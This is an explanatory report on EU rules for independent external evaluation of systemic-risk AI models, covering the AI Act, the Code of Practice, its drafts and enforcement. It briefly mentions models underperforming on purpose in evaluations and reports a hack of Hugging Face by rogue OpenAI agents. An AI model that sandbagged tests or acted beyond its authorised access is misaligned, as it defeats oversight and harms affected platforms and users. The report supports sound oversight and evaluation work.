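# Independent External Evaluation of Systemic-Risk AI Models under EU Rules

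## What are systemic-risk models, and what do the EU rules ask of their providers?

Independent external evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people or organisations outside the company that developed it. It is part of the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models. These rules are based on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A code of practice from July 2025 commits the companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders test these models before release, with two exemptions.

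### Which models and companies the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, such models form the basis for a range of downstream AI systems, so a fault in one model can appear in many products.

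The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. A company based in California or Hangzhou is a provider if it offers its model in the EU. It is still a provider if it offers the model only as part of a finished product, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, training it a little further for its own purposes, becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases.

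Providers of a small group of these models have heavier duties. The Act calls this group "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which this report shortens to systemic-risk models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through whatever others build on the model. The impact can come from the number of people the models reach or from harm they could foreseeably do to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

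A model can be classed as a systemic-risk model in two ways, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 2026. First, it qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A machine that performed a billion billion of them every second would need almost four months to reach the threshold. Second, the Commission can designate a model that it decides has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises it.

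Training compute is a crude, indirect measure of what a model can do, and the law allows for error in both directions. A dangerous model below the compute threshold can still be designated as a systemic-risk model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes how a provider above the threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold as the technology changes.

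### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

Article 55 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, sets out the extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. These duties bind every such provider, but the article does not specify how much testing is enough.

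The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts, provides more detail. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Of its three chapters, only the Safety and Security Chapter deals with Article 55, while the chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models.

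That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has ten commitments, each with more specific measures, and four appendices with much of the technical detail. A signatory agrees to write a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for managing systemic risk. For each model, it also agrees to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, guard against misuse and theft, and report to the regulator before release and after any serious incident. The remaining commitments cover how the company assigns responsibility and what records it keeps. The drafters state at the outset that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

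The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It receives the signatories' frameworks and model reports and chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their reading of the Code consistent. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 experts, and the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing.

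### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. They include the large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and France's Mistral AI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

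A company on this list may not have a systemic-risk model, and may not even have accepted the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, that chapter is optional for providers that neither develop such a model nor intend to, and the list does not show which of the smaller firms have signed it. The list also includes only signatories that agree to appear, which may partly explain why it is shorter than the 26 names in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

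Meta, the most prominent non-signatory, announced before the first signatures came in that it would not sign the Code. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and the other major Chinese developers have not signed either. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model still has the same duties under Article 55 of the Act, and must convince the AI Office by some other route that it meets them. However, it has not made the detailed commitment to bring in outside testers, which is in the Code.

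### The full risk assessment

A signatory must complete what the Code calls a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process (full risk assessment for short) before placing a systemic-risk model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, analyses each one, and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may release the model only when it has found the risks acceptable.

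Four risks are compulsory. Every signatory has to assess these "specified systemic risks" for every systemic-risk model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to design or acquire a weapon.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
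- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond these four. Samwald and colleagues list many places to start, including major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power.

Model evaluation is one of several sources of evidence in the analysis step. The others are research that concerns no particular model (literature reviews, incident databases, interviews with experts), a worked-out account of how the harm could come about, an estimate of its probability and severity, and monitoring after release. The signatory reports the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, where it must also justify its decision to release the model. Between full assessments,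 signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute. They must repeat the full assessment when something materially undermines the old one, for instance when further training or access to new tools changes what the model can do. For a signatory's most capable models, a new full assessment is due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

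The signatory largely decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of risk in its framework, explains how it will use them, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office therefore has to enforce the rules using definitions over which it has little power. She argues that providers choose what counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as choices. The objection has force, and it explains much of the interest in outside testers, who can produce evidence about the model independently of the provider even though they cannot change its tiers.

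### What a model evaluation is, and who carries it out

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are sets of questions with known answers, and others are tasks for the model to complete with software tools. In red-teaming, another kind of evaluation, testers act as attackers. Human uplift studies are more elaborate. To find out whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, researchers might recruit people without specialist training and give them all the same harmless stand-in for a step in the process. One group would use the model and the other only a search engine. If the group with the model does markedly better, the difference is the model's "uplift".

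A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too little computing time, or failed to notice that it was underperforming on purpose. The Code therefore has signatories try to draw out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a relevant malicious user could. The quality of an evaluation depends a good deal on the testers' skill and on what the provider lets them do with the model.

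The people who test a systemic-risk model may work for the provider, an outside organisation it has engaged, or the Commission. Commentators often call all of this testing "evaluation", although the tests differ in who starts them and what happens to the results.

The provider's own staff routinely test the model, and their results go into the full risk assessment. The Code adds testing by "independent external evaluators". The provider looks for these evaluators, selects them and gives them access. It still decides whether to release the model, but must state in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision.

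Article 92 of the Act empowers the Commission to evaluate a model as an act of supervision, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. An expert appointed by the Commission is also independent of the provider, but answers to the regulator, and the provider cannot choose someone else. The Code does not make such an evaluation a routine step before release. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to start by talking with providers, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

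### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Commission could not penalise breaches during the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

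The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page covers both intentional and negligent breaches. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving misleading information, or refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

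The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, would not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external model evaluators and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside. Not every provider received the questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

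The requests followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies, including a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter carries an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. The groups want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results independently, because the most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about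 their own models.

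## Does the AI Act itself require independent external evaluation?

No article of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to have outsiders test it. That duty comes from the Code, which applies only to the companies that signed it. But the Act does require every such provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and this requirement is broad enough that the AI Office could find an assessment inadequate partly because nobody outside the company took part. How broadly the requirement is interpreted matters most for companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and Alibaba.

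### What the text contains

Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The full wording, in *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, does not mention independent, external or third-party testers. A provider can hire a contractor for some of the work, but it can also satisfy this wording with its own staff.

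The Act mentions external testing in two less prominent places, recital 114 and Annex XI. The recital is part of the preamble, which gives the legislature's reasons. Its text, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, calls for the necessary evaluations, especially before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Annex XI lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Section 2, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires a detailed description, "where applicable", of measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing".

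Both passages are narrower than the Code. The phrase in the recital most naturally applies to adversarial testing, and the annex refers to it explicitly, so even if there were a duty here, it would not clearly extend to benchmarks or human uplift studies. The annex also omits the word "independent", so a red team that the provider hires, briefs and directs would count as external.

Annex XI, through Article 53(1)(a), requires providers only to keep documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. A provider that used no outside testers therefore does not breach the annex by describing no external testing. The Commission can amend the annex as the technology develops, under the provisions set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It could perhaps use this power to make providers explain why they used no outside testers, but a duty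 to hire them would be much harder to defend, because the annex is a list of documents.

### Why the wording points to no duty

The simplest argument that the Act does not require external evaluation rests on the word "or" in recital 114. If testing may be internal or external, a provider that tests internally has chosen an option the legislature offered. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* took this view when discussing the Code's first draft, noting that the Act did not yet provide for external audits of the kind the drafters proposed.

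The "or" rules out a duty to use external testing in every case, but it leaves open a duty in some cases, because "as appropriate" must also mean something. Those words would add almost nothing if the provider alone decided what is appropriate. If the answer instead depends on facts such as how dangerous the model might be and how skilled the provider's own testers are, internal testing may not be appropriate for every model.

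Recitals create no obligations by themselves. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that authorities and courts nevertheless read the articles in light of them. Recital 114 therefore imposes no duty, but it can guide the interpretation of Article 55, mostly in the provider's favour. The legislators mentioned outside testing in the preamble but left it out of the article, which seems deliberate.

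A comparison with the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems supports the same conclusion. These systems, which are intended for sensitive uses or serve as safety components of certain products, are a separate category from systemic-risk models. Before putting one on the market, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out when a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by the authorities, must take part. According to the EUR-Lex text of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, the designation rules for these bodies currently cover only biometric systems among the sensitive uses in Annex III. AI in products already covered by EU product law follows the procedure in that law, and a manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment merely because a product contains a high-risk AI component.

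The legislators used outside assessment sparingly even for high-risk systems, and they wrote detailed rules where they did. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a recent example. The AI Office is now responsible for the third-party assessment of certain high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. Article 55 has no comparable rules on how outside evaluators are designated, what qualifications they need, or who pays them.

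The comparison is strong evidence against a general duty to obtain an outsider's approval before releasing a model, but weaker evidence on whether a good risk assessment sometimes needs outside testers. A conformity assessment checks a system against requirements that the Act lists in some detail. Article 55 instead states broad duties and leaves codes and standards to fill them in, so the absence of a particular method from its text means less.

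Two comparisons closer to Article 55 are arguably better evidence of what the legislators intended. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before requesting access, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider about, among other things, its "internal testing of the model". The legislators seem to have pictured providers testing their own models, with the Commission bringing in outside experts where it needed them.

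The other comparison is with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A recital of the Digital Omnibus refers to that law's separate obligations on risk assessment (Article 34), mitigation (Article 35) and audit (Article 37) for very large platforms and search engines. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act combines assessment and mitigation, but nothing in Article 55 corresponds to the audit obligation. Legislators had already put all three obligations into one law on systemic risk, so they knew how to add an audit duty to the AI Act.

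The Act does require one kind of check by another party. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and fulfilled its duties, including those in Article 55 where they apply. If the representative has reason to think the provider is in breach, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. However, Article 54 does not require the representative to test the model or to be independent of the provider, so this check is no substitute for an external evaluation.

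### How a duty could still arise

The argument that the Act requires independent external evaluation in practice starts from Article 55(1)(b). Under it, providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The provision prescribes no method, but a provider does not comply if its method cannot reveal the risk.

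Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold but employs nobody who knows how to culture a virus. It cannot tell whether the model's answers would help someone make a biological weapon. It could get the expertise it needs by engaging an outside laboratory or by hiring three virologists. The duty to assess therefore implies that evaluators must be competent, but does not by itself imply that they must be independent. An argument for independence also needs the premise that a provider's own results, however competently produced, are not good enough evidence because the provider benefits when the estimated risk is low.

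The AI Office comes close to supplying that premise in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a European Commission page published on 21 October 2026 with a workshop report on evaluators. It says qualified and independent evaluators are crucial if model evaluations are to be a credible input to assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It also calls their involvement "a key element" in that work, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) and specified in the Code.

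This statement is the best official support for a duty, but it is not very strong. It is ambiguous because "set out in" Article 55(1)(b) may refer to the involvement of external evaluators or only to the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks. The second reading fits the article, which does not mention evaluators. The statement also introduces a workshop report, not a formal decision or guidelines on Article 55, and the European Commission notes that the report gives the Office's current views, which may change. The statement is good evidence of what the regulator will ask about, but much weaker evidence of what the law requires, because the Court of Justice has the final word on the Act's meaning.

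The vagueness of "systemic risk" gives the Office some discretion. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about these models rather than resolving it, making systemic risk a flexible yet uncertain legal category. If so, the standard for an adequate assessment can become stricter as models become more capable, without any change to the text. But flexible wording is also a risk for the regulator. If the Commission fined a company solely for not hiring outside evaluators, the company would have the obvious defence that no provision required it to hire them.

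In Article 55(1)(a), "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools used in an evaluation, not who carries it out, and a company's own staff can apply an advanced protocol. This weakens a further argument for requiring outside testing, which holds that such testing becomes part of the state of the art if the leading developers routinely use it.

The Code's definition is broader. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, and "governance" could easily include using outside evaluators. They add that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least this standard, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. These passages explain why the Code asks for external evaluators, but a definition in a voluntary code cannot settle what the same phrase means in the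 Act. For now, this argument is weaker than the one from Article 55(1)(b), though it may become stronger if outside protocols come to depend on independence, for example because the testers keep their questions secret from the developer.

The Code is also evidence that the Act does not require external evaluation in every case. It exempts signatories in two situations, one of which is when they searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The Commission has confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and a code with those exemptions could hardly be adequate if Article 55 always required external evaluation. The most defensible reading is therefore that the Act requires a sound assessment, which may need outside testing depending on the model, the risk and the provider.

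### What a company that has not signed must show

Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither adheres to the Code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The paragraph does not define "adequate" or list acceptable evidence.

The Code is the obvious benchmark because the Commission has already accepted it. A company that does everything in the Code except engage external evaluators would have to explain what it does instead. It would not have to copy every measure, because the word "alternative" would then mean nothing. Samwald and colleagues themselves write that innovations deserve recognition if a provider can show that they achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently.

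Purely internal testing could probably satisfy the AI Office for some models. If a model's abilities lie well behind those of others already on the market, the Office can usually check the company's results against public research on similar models. For a model that leads the field in, say, finding software vulnerabilities, no such comparison exists, and the Office would have little to rely on except the developer's own account. A company in that position could strengthen its case by separating its testers from the team that wants to release the model, keeping complete records of every test run, and offering to let the Office repeat the tests. The Act requires none of these steps, but they would answer the doubt about credibility that leads the Office to favour external evaluators.

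If the Office remains unconvinced, it can press the company in several ways, but apparently none leads directly to an external evaluator of the kind in the Code. In Osborne Clarke's text of Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the provision does not mention Article 55. The Commission may ask for measures to mitigate systemic risks if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An instruction to hire an outside tester does not fit easily under any of these powers, because testing a model assesses risk rather than mitigating it. The Commission could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but it would have to show that the assessment was inadequate, and the absence of outside evaluators alone would probably not be enough.

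The AI Office's most practical option is to conduct its own evaluation of the model, which Article 92 permits when the information a provider has supplied is insufficient to assess compliance. A company that refuses to choose an external evaluator may therefore be evaluated by one the Commission has chosen. This gives non-signatories a reason to arrange outside testing voluntarily, at least for their most capable models. The August 2026 requests for information covered the access that developers give to external evaluators, which suggests that the Office considers the subject relevant to Article 55.

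### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It did not amend Article 55, Article 92 or Annex XI. In the Future of Life Institute's list of amendments, the only change to Article 56, which covers codes of practice, is a new paragraph 6.

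Under the new paragraph, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The old version also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity within the Union, a power the new paragraph removes. The Commission might have used that power to extend the Code's rule on external evaluators to companies that hadn't signed, though it was never clear how far a general approval would have bound them.

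Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), a provision about authorised representatives, which is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2). The intention is clear enough that signatories have little to fear from either error, even though a literal reading of Article 55(2) might seem to leave them all in the same position as Meta.

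The Omnibus did not add external evaluators to Article 55, but this is weak evidence either way of whether the Act requires them. Parliament and the Council could have added them. By July 2026 the Code was a year old, everybody involved knew that it asked for external evaluators, and the Omnibus itself gave the AI Office a new power to appoint "independent external experts and auditors" when it supervises certain AI systems. But the Omnibus was a simplification law, mainly about high-risk systems, and it hardly touched this subject.

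### Why signing is not conclusive proof

Article 55(2) gives harmonised standards more legal weight than codes. A provider that complies with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, has a presumption of conformity for the obligations the standard covers, so the Commission would need grounds to conclude that the provider does not comply. A signatory to the Code may only "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes the legal effect of codes as limited and confirms that they grant no presumption of conformity.

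When the Commission confirmed the Code as adequate, it assessed the Code itself, not any company's conduct. A signatory could use well-qualified evaluators, follow every step of the procedure and still misjudge an obvious risk, in which case it would hardly have met its duty under Article 55(1)(b). Because the Code is voluntary, departing from one of its measures does not in itself breach the Act, but the company can no longer rely on the Code for that subject and has to justify what it did in some other way.

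According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories also agree to interpret the safety chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office's views on external evaluators may therefore affect signatories sooner than other providers, although a workshop report may not count as such guidance.

Providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. If the standard includes external evaluation, providers that want the presumption of conformity will have to arrange it. If the standard accepts internal testing alone, a company that follows it could have stronger legal protection than the Code's signatories have now, even if they use outside testers and the company does not.

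## How did the external evaluation duty change while the Code was drafted?

All three drafts of the Code and the final text include a duty to use outside testers, but its scope changed each time. The November 2024 draft made it a broad commitment with no listed exemptions. The December 2024 draft applied it to only some risks of some models. The March 2025 draft made outside assessment the default, with exemptions. The final text of July 2025 kept that structure but limited the outside testers' task to model evaluations.

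The AI Office appointed the chairs of four working groups to draft the Code. The chairs revised the text after each round of comments from companies, academics and civil society. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, which invited them to a meeting on 11 December 2024, according to a Commission timeline. In the second and third drafts, the chairs added notes on what they had changed and why. The notes summarise the industry's objections to external testing, but attribute them only to "providers" or "stakeholders".

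### November 2024: no listed exemptions

Measure 17 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every systemic-risk model, for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The testing was meant to assess risks and safeguards more accurately and to give people outside the company some assurance. The experts could also review the provider's own evidence, its safety framework and its report on the model. After release, signatories had to enable "meaningful independent testing", for instance by giving researchers access, resources and a promise not to retaliate against legitimate research.

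This was less strict than it sounds, because the drafters did not define "sufficient" and qualified the overall commitment with "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". They also listed unsettled questions, including when outside assessment before release would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". The later exemptions for similar models and failed searches for evaluators address these questions, so the drafters were already considering limits before anyone had commented on the draft.

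The Decoder raised two practical problems with this draft. It was unclear whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models, and outside testers would gain detailed technical knowledge that they would have to keep confidential. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), the draft as a whole introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Although signing the code is voluntary, the firm expected the final text to heavily influence how the Commission applied the Act, in which case not signing would offer a company only limited protection from the additional obligations.

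### December 2024: outside assessment under conditions

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made the duty more specific and much narrower. Signatories had to have qualified external assessors carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment before release, but only for a systemic risk that met one of two conditions:

- The provider could not show with sufficient evidence that the model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market.
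- The provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the work required information sensitive to national security.

The exemption for similarly safe models first appeared here, although the drafters worded it as a condition for the duty. A company could release a new model without outside assessment if the model closely resembled an existing one and the company's own testers were competent. A company with no biologists would still have needed outside help with biological risk.

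The exemption for a failed search appeared in the same draft. If a signatory started looking early and in good faith but found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own assessment. It had to justify the lack of an external assessment in its Model Report.

The chairs said that some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft, while others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers objected that the evaluation field was still young, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that a strict mandate could in practice become a pre-approval regime. Under such a regime, a company could not release a model until an outsider had assessed it, so a slow or critical assessor might in effect have a veto.

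The chairs responded by making the Model Report due to the AI Office at release, rather than before the release decision as in the first draft. Signatories could also reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded their disagreement in the report. These changes addressed the objection about a veto but not the complaint about cost and delay, since signatories still had to wait for the assessment where the duty applied.

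The chairs' clearest legal explanation for limiting the duty was that the conditions reflected their interpretation of recital 114, which refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". On this interpretation, the Code specified when external testing was appropriate.

### March 2025: outside assessment by default

The third draft made independent external assessment the default requirement for every systemic risk a signatory had identified, unless the model qualified for one of two exemptions. The first covered a "safely derived model", broadly one developed from another model that counted as safe. The second covered a model at least as safe as another systemic-risk model on the market. A provider's lack of expertise no longer triggered the duty by itself, but the people who compared the models had to be qualified.

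Stakeholders had asked the chairs what similarity meant and what evidence would be enough, so the draft set criteria for both the older model and the new one. The older model had to have gone through the Code's risk process or been on the market before 2 May 2025, and it had to have no known material safety flaws. The signatory also needed enough information about it to compare the two. The new model could not score higher on the relevant benchmarks or have more capabilities than the older one.

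Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed this part of the draft because it made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from external assessment, though she thought the Code's safeguards as a whole had been considerably diluted since the first draft. Her view of this measure is fair, because a list of criteria gives a provider less room to exempt itself than a general test of "sufficient evidence". But the provider still made the comparison itself.

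The rule for signatories that could not find an assessor also became stricter. They had to use their best efforts to find one, for instance through a public call lasting at least two weeks. If they still found nobody, they had to consider the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. In December, a written justification had been enough.

The chairs accommodated the providers in other respects. They delayed the start of the duty until 2 November 2025 because of continuing concern that there were too few mature evaluators. They confirmed that a provider could reject an assessor who would not protect its trade secrets, even if no other qualified assessor was available. The previous draft had mentioned the AI Office as a possible assessor, which worried some stakeholders, so the chairs explained that the Office would not necessarily have a role before release.

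The December draft's list of assessor qualifications included "sufficient levels of independence from the provider", with safeguards such as conflict-of-interest policies and contracts to ensure impartial results. The March draft added "independent" to the assessors' title, but its list of qualifications covered only expertise, information security and, where needed, confidentiality. The chairs did not explain this change in their notes.

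### Access and publication

The terms for external evaluators also changed between the second and third drafts. Some of the December terms below were only "potential" performance indicators, a category the chairs dropped in March.

| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and time before release | "Sufficient" access, information, time and resources | A detailed list of types of access, with 20 business days as an example of enough time |
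| Records of test runs | The provider does not retain the experiments | The provider does not store and analyse inputs and outputs without express permission |
| Reporting of results from before release | Assessors can report independently, with guarantees against retaliation | No such term in the measure on assessment before release |
| Access after release | "Secure and non-restrictive" access to released models | Access through an API to released models and to versions without certain safeguards, with free credits for non-commercial research |
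| Publication after release | Potential indicator: a policy allowing publication after a 60-day notification period | A wait of at most 30 days after notifying the provider, unless publication would significantly increase systemic risk |

After complaints about the phrase "non-restrictive access", the chairs clarified that access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, was sufficient, and that providers could set stricter criteria for more sensitive versions. The Code dropped the broad wording but gave researchers a specific claim to access models without some of their safeguards. Testing these models can reveal dangerous abilities that are hidden in the public version.

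Access before release became much better defined. Where the work required it, assessors could fine-tune the model, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and use a version without safeguards. In some cases they could also inspect all the model's internals (white-box access). But signatories had to provide the least access sufficient for rigorous work, because wider access makes the model easier to steal.

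The maximum wait before publishing research done after a model's release fell to half the period in the December indicator, but the measure no longer included an explicit right to report the results of pre-release assessments independently. The chairs' note on the measure covers neither change.

### The public case for mandatory testing

Nine days after the third draft came out, Lisa Soder of interface, a think tank, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, another policy organisation, published *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025). They called external assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process and reported mounting opposition from industry representatives. They argued that a provider's own tests were not credible enough.

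Soder and Oueslati's main argument is that a company profits from releasing its model and so has an incentive to get reassuring evaluation results. Testers have a great deal of discretion over methods, which gives the company many ways to get them. Soder and Oueslati compare this to writing one's own exam and then grading it, and they cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that conflicts of interest undermine internal checks.

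The argument about discretion is strong, but two of the three examples support it poorly. Enron and Wirecard both paid outside auditors, who approved misleading accounts for years. Boeing is a better example, because its own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. The cases show that internal checks can fail and that hiring an outsider may not solve the problem.

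The two authors also point to other EU laws, under which medical devices and machines can require third-party assessment and very large online platforms must undergo an external audit every year. They ask why the most powerful AI models should be exempt when syringes and boilers need outside checks. The comparison is reasonable as policy, but it does not resolve the objection that the Code exceeds the Act, since Article 55 does not require external evaluation.

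Soder and Oueslati also reject the claim that mandatory testing would hold back innovation. A small European company that builds a product on a large American model cannot usually make the developer prove that the model is safe. One independent assessment would help all such companies that build on the model, and its cost would be minimal for a developer spending millions or billions on training. Marcus similarly said that testing, monitoring and transparency cost a small fraction of what developers spend on computing power for training.

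They proposed to address the shortage of evaluators by making the duty more certain, because new evaluation organisations would be more willing to enter the market if they knew that providers would need them. External assessment would be the default, with an exemption only when a four-week search had found no qualified assessor. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and public money to help the market grow. A default duty with this exemption is a better response to scarcity than a voluntary one, since a shortage justifies an exemption only while it lasts. However, the proposal would have required outside assessment even for a model nearly identical to one already tested, where the benefit is smallest.

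### July 2025: the final text

The final version, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the exemptions for similarly safe models and for failed searches for evaluators, but dropped the separate exemption for "safely derived" models. It also moved the duty from its own commitment to Appendix 3.5. The duty is still mandatory for signatories, because the appendix specifies evaluations that they must carry out in the full risk assessment.

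The most important change was that the external evaluators' task became narrower. The March draft required signatories to obtain independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the July version kept only the model evaluations. An external evaluator may find that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, but Appendix 3.5 does not require the evaluator to judge whether the provider's whole analysis of that risk is sound.

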